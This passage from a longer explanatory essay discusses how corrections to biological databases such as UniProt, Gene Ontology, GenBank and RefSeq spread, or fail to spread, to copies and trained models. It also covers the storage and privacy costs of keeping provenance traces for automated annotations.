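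Counts from 2025 onwards are even less informative about corrections. UniProt (2025) expected its move to reference proteomes to cut the number of proteins by up to 43%. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 125.9 million entries that UniProt had removed from its main database during 2025 and now kept only in UniParc, its sequence archive. Another 58.8 million were due for removal in 2026. UniProt was reducing redundancy, so an entry's removal is not evidence that its annotation was wrong.

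The move also makes some faults harder to trace. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder found that all 686 proteins in one InterPro family, IPR022748, were due to leave the main database. If a curator later found a mistake in that family's description, a search there would return none of the affected proteins, though older downloads would still contain all 686.

### Two thousand annotations reviewed by hand

Recomputing doesn't work for annotations that people made by reading papers. The Gene Ontology (GO) faced this problem when it retired a group of terms that included "methylated histone binding". Histones are the proteins that DNA wraps around, and cells control genes partly by adding chemical marks to histones. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the old terms recorded that a protein attached to a marked histone but not what it did there.

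The new terms distinguish proteins that add a mark ("writers"), remove one ("erasers") or recognise one ("readers"). An old annotation could correspond to any of the three, so software couldn't simply swap one term for another. Curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

Finding those annotations was easy because each one contained the identifier of the retired term. Choosing their replacements took much more work, and no label could have shown which replacement was right. At five minutes each, as in the invented case, 2,000 annotations would take about 170 hours.

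The Gene Ontology removed 4,173 terms in the three years to July 2025. It now marks old terms as obsolete instead of merging them into new ones and, where there is a direct successor, adds a "replaced_by" field with the new term's identifier. Someone with an old copy can use this field to update many annotations automatically and see which ones need a person's judgement.

### Errors that only the submitter may correct

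In GenBank and its partner archives in Europe and Japan, only the submitter of a sequence can correct it, as *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains. RefSeq re-annotates a selection of the same sequences, and its staff can update their own versions.

Kryukov and Imanishi (2016), in *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, searched 45,735 genomes and found human DNA in 154 that should have had none. Most of the contaminating sequences had been in the human reference genome for over a decade, so comparing the genomes with it before submission could have caught them. Kryukov and Imanishi recommended revising the contaminated genomes.

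Seven years later, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank and RefSeq, reported a large clean-up. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that compares each piece of a genome with a large reference collection and flags pieces that seem to come from another kind of organism. One server screened 28,774 genomes of animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes in 18 days.

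People then had to decide what to do about the results. Staff reviewed the worst cases by hand. They replaced some genomes with better versions and removed others. For the rest, they contacted the submitters and then suppressed the contaminating sequences in both databases. The published version of *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (2024) gives these results:

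| | RefSeq | GenBank |
|---|---|---|
| Who can correct a record | NCBI's staff | Only the submitter |
| What NCBI did | Cleaned 124 eukaryote genomes and removed 1,284 prokaryote genomes | Cleaned 100 genomes and flagged 409 as "contaminated" |
| Contamination after the clean-up | 0.01% of the sequence | 0.16% of the sequence |

Cleaning 124 RefSeq genomes removed 79,593 sequences, which had carried 30,356 supposed proteins. Contamination had fallen 90% from its 2020 peak in RefSeq's eukaryotes and 53% in its prokaryotes. GenBank's share of contaminated sequence had not improved over time, even though half of its contamination came from just 161 genomes. Who can edit each database is not the only reason for the difference, because RefSeq already had stricter entry rules.

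The archive adds the "contaminated" flag to records it can't change. The flag warns people who look up the genome, but the contaminating sequences stay in the record, and software that doesn't check the flag can still read them. NCBI also publishes the screening results for every genome so users can filter out the bad sequences. In May 2023, it began to phase in the screening program for new submissions.

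Faulty records can also make good ones look wrong. An earlier tool, Conterminator, flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome from 2009 as contaminated. But some of the sequences it compared them with were themselves contaminated, including a supposed plant sequence that contained mouse DNA. Deleting every flagged sequence would have removed real mouse sequences.

The clean-up also left gaps. *ParaRef* (2025) describes contamination as still pervasive in less well-curated groups such as parasites. It reports screening 831 published parasite genomes and building a separate, cleaned collection. This helps the collection's users, but somebody has to keep another copy up to date.

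### Why corrections don't reach every copy

A correction can reach a copied record only if the copy is linked to the original. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* points out that databases often don't document where a copied annotation came from and don't always pass on updates to dependent records. One sequence in GenBank can lead to separate records in RefSeq, TrEMBL and several other databases, and an error may need correcting in all of them.

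UniParc has a better system for sequences. Each record lists the databases its sequence came from, with identifiers and version numbers, and shows whether the sequence still exists in each one. If annotations had the same kind of link, the second database in the invented case could have checked automatically whether the first had withdrawn any of its 480 copies.

Changes in one database can take a long time to reach another, even when the two are well connected. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* describe an update that aligned the database's predicted protein structures with UniProt release 2025_03. Of the 214.7 million structures in version 4, the update to version 6 removed 39.3 million and changed 276,539. UniProt began its large reorganisation in the next release, so the two databases soon differed again.

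Downloaded files don't update unless somebody replaces them. MaizeGDB made its files of ProtNLM names from release 2022_04, just before UniProt began to rename proteins. The files' notes include the release number, so a careful user can tell that some names may be out of date. Without it, the user would have to compare every name with the current database.

Researchers need a frozen copy of the original data to reproduce an old result, but the copy can cause problems when somebody uses it for new work or combines it with newer data. *OBLX* (2026), a pipeline that assembles reference data, avoids mismatches by finding which UniProt release a given version of the Ensembl genome database used, then downloading that release. This makes the files consistent with one another, but they will still contain any errors in those releases.

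Correcting a database record doesn't correct models already trained on it. ProtNLM's developers trained it on names from both the reviewed and unreviewed parts of UniProt, after removing names they considered unsuitable. If a wrong name got through, the model could keep giving it to other proteins even after UniProt corrected it. InterPro's smaller language model, which was trained on GPT-4's descriptions, could likewise keep repeating errors from those descriptions after they were corrected.

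Retraining solves this if the developers start from corrected data. UniProt comes close to doing so routinely with ARBA. Large language models are much more expensive to train, so their developers do it less often. They should at least publish which data release they trained on, so users can check whether a correction came before or after it.

Converting a file to another format can also remove information needed to correct its records. For example, an annotation from version 2 that ends up with GO's general code IEA looks like the output of any other automatic system. Keeping the original record's identifier in the new file would prevent most of the damage, even if the new format has no field for the model.

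### What a full trace costs

A version number takes up a few bytes, while a full trace can take up a lot of storage and be awkward to share. But a trace can narrow a search further than a label can. Suppose version 2 made mistakes only when it received a shortened copy of a paper. If the traces show that this happened for 400 of its 1,200 annotations, the staff can recheck only those 400 and still find all 360 errors, in 33 hours instead of 100.

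Text takes little storage. If each of the 10,000 annotations in the invented case had a 50-kilobyte trace with its prompt and reply, the traces would total 500 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If an agent also saved 200 megabytes of intermediate data per annotation, the total would be about two terabytes, and a small laboratory might reasonably object to storing that much.

InterPro probably could have published more than one sample input. Blum and colleagues had the prompts and replies for 5,559 families, which they used to train and test their smaller model. At 20 kilobytes per family, these would total about 110 megabytes. Privacy is unlikely to have been an obstacle, because they contain information from a public database.

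Privacy is a much bigger problem for the kidney laboratory, whose prompts might include a patient's age, diagnosis and treatment. A company may also want to keep its prompts secret from competitors. Someone has to remove such details before publication, which takes time they could spend checking annotations. InterPro's few curators, for example, would struggle to justify editing thousands of logs that nobody may ever read.

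A laboratory could keep full traces only for consequential steps. For the kidney table, these would include choosing the cell names and discarding damaged cells, but not drawing the figures. Because people can misjudge which steps will matter, as the oil simulation showed, the laboratory could instead keep everything for the first year or two, when users are most likely to report problems. It could then delete the traces of routine steps.

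Another option is to publish a hash of each trace and release the contents on request. An investigator who later receives the trace can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published. Hashes of the individual input files would also help find affected records. If a file turned out to be faulty, anyone who had it could compute its hash and search for matches without seeing the private traces. The search would miss copies in another format, though.

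A hash can reveal private information in the prompt it was made from. An outsider who knew everything in a prompt except a patient's date of birth would have only about 36,500 dates to try for the past century, and a computer could test them all in under a second. Adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it prevents this, but also prevents outsiders from searching for matches. A laboratory could therefore use plain hashes for public input files and add random strings for anything about patients.

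Releasing contents on request also works only if somebody still has them. Researchers change jobs and laboratories close, and a hash is useless once the file it was computed from is gone. A repository that accepts restricted files could hold the traces instead and control who may read them.
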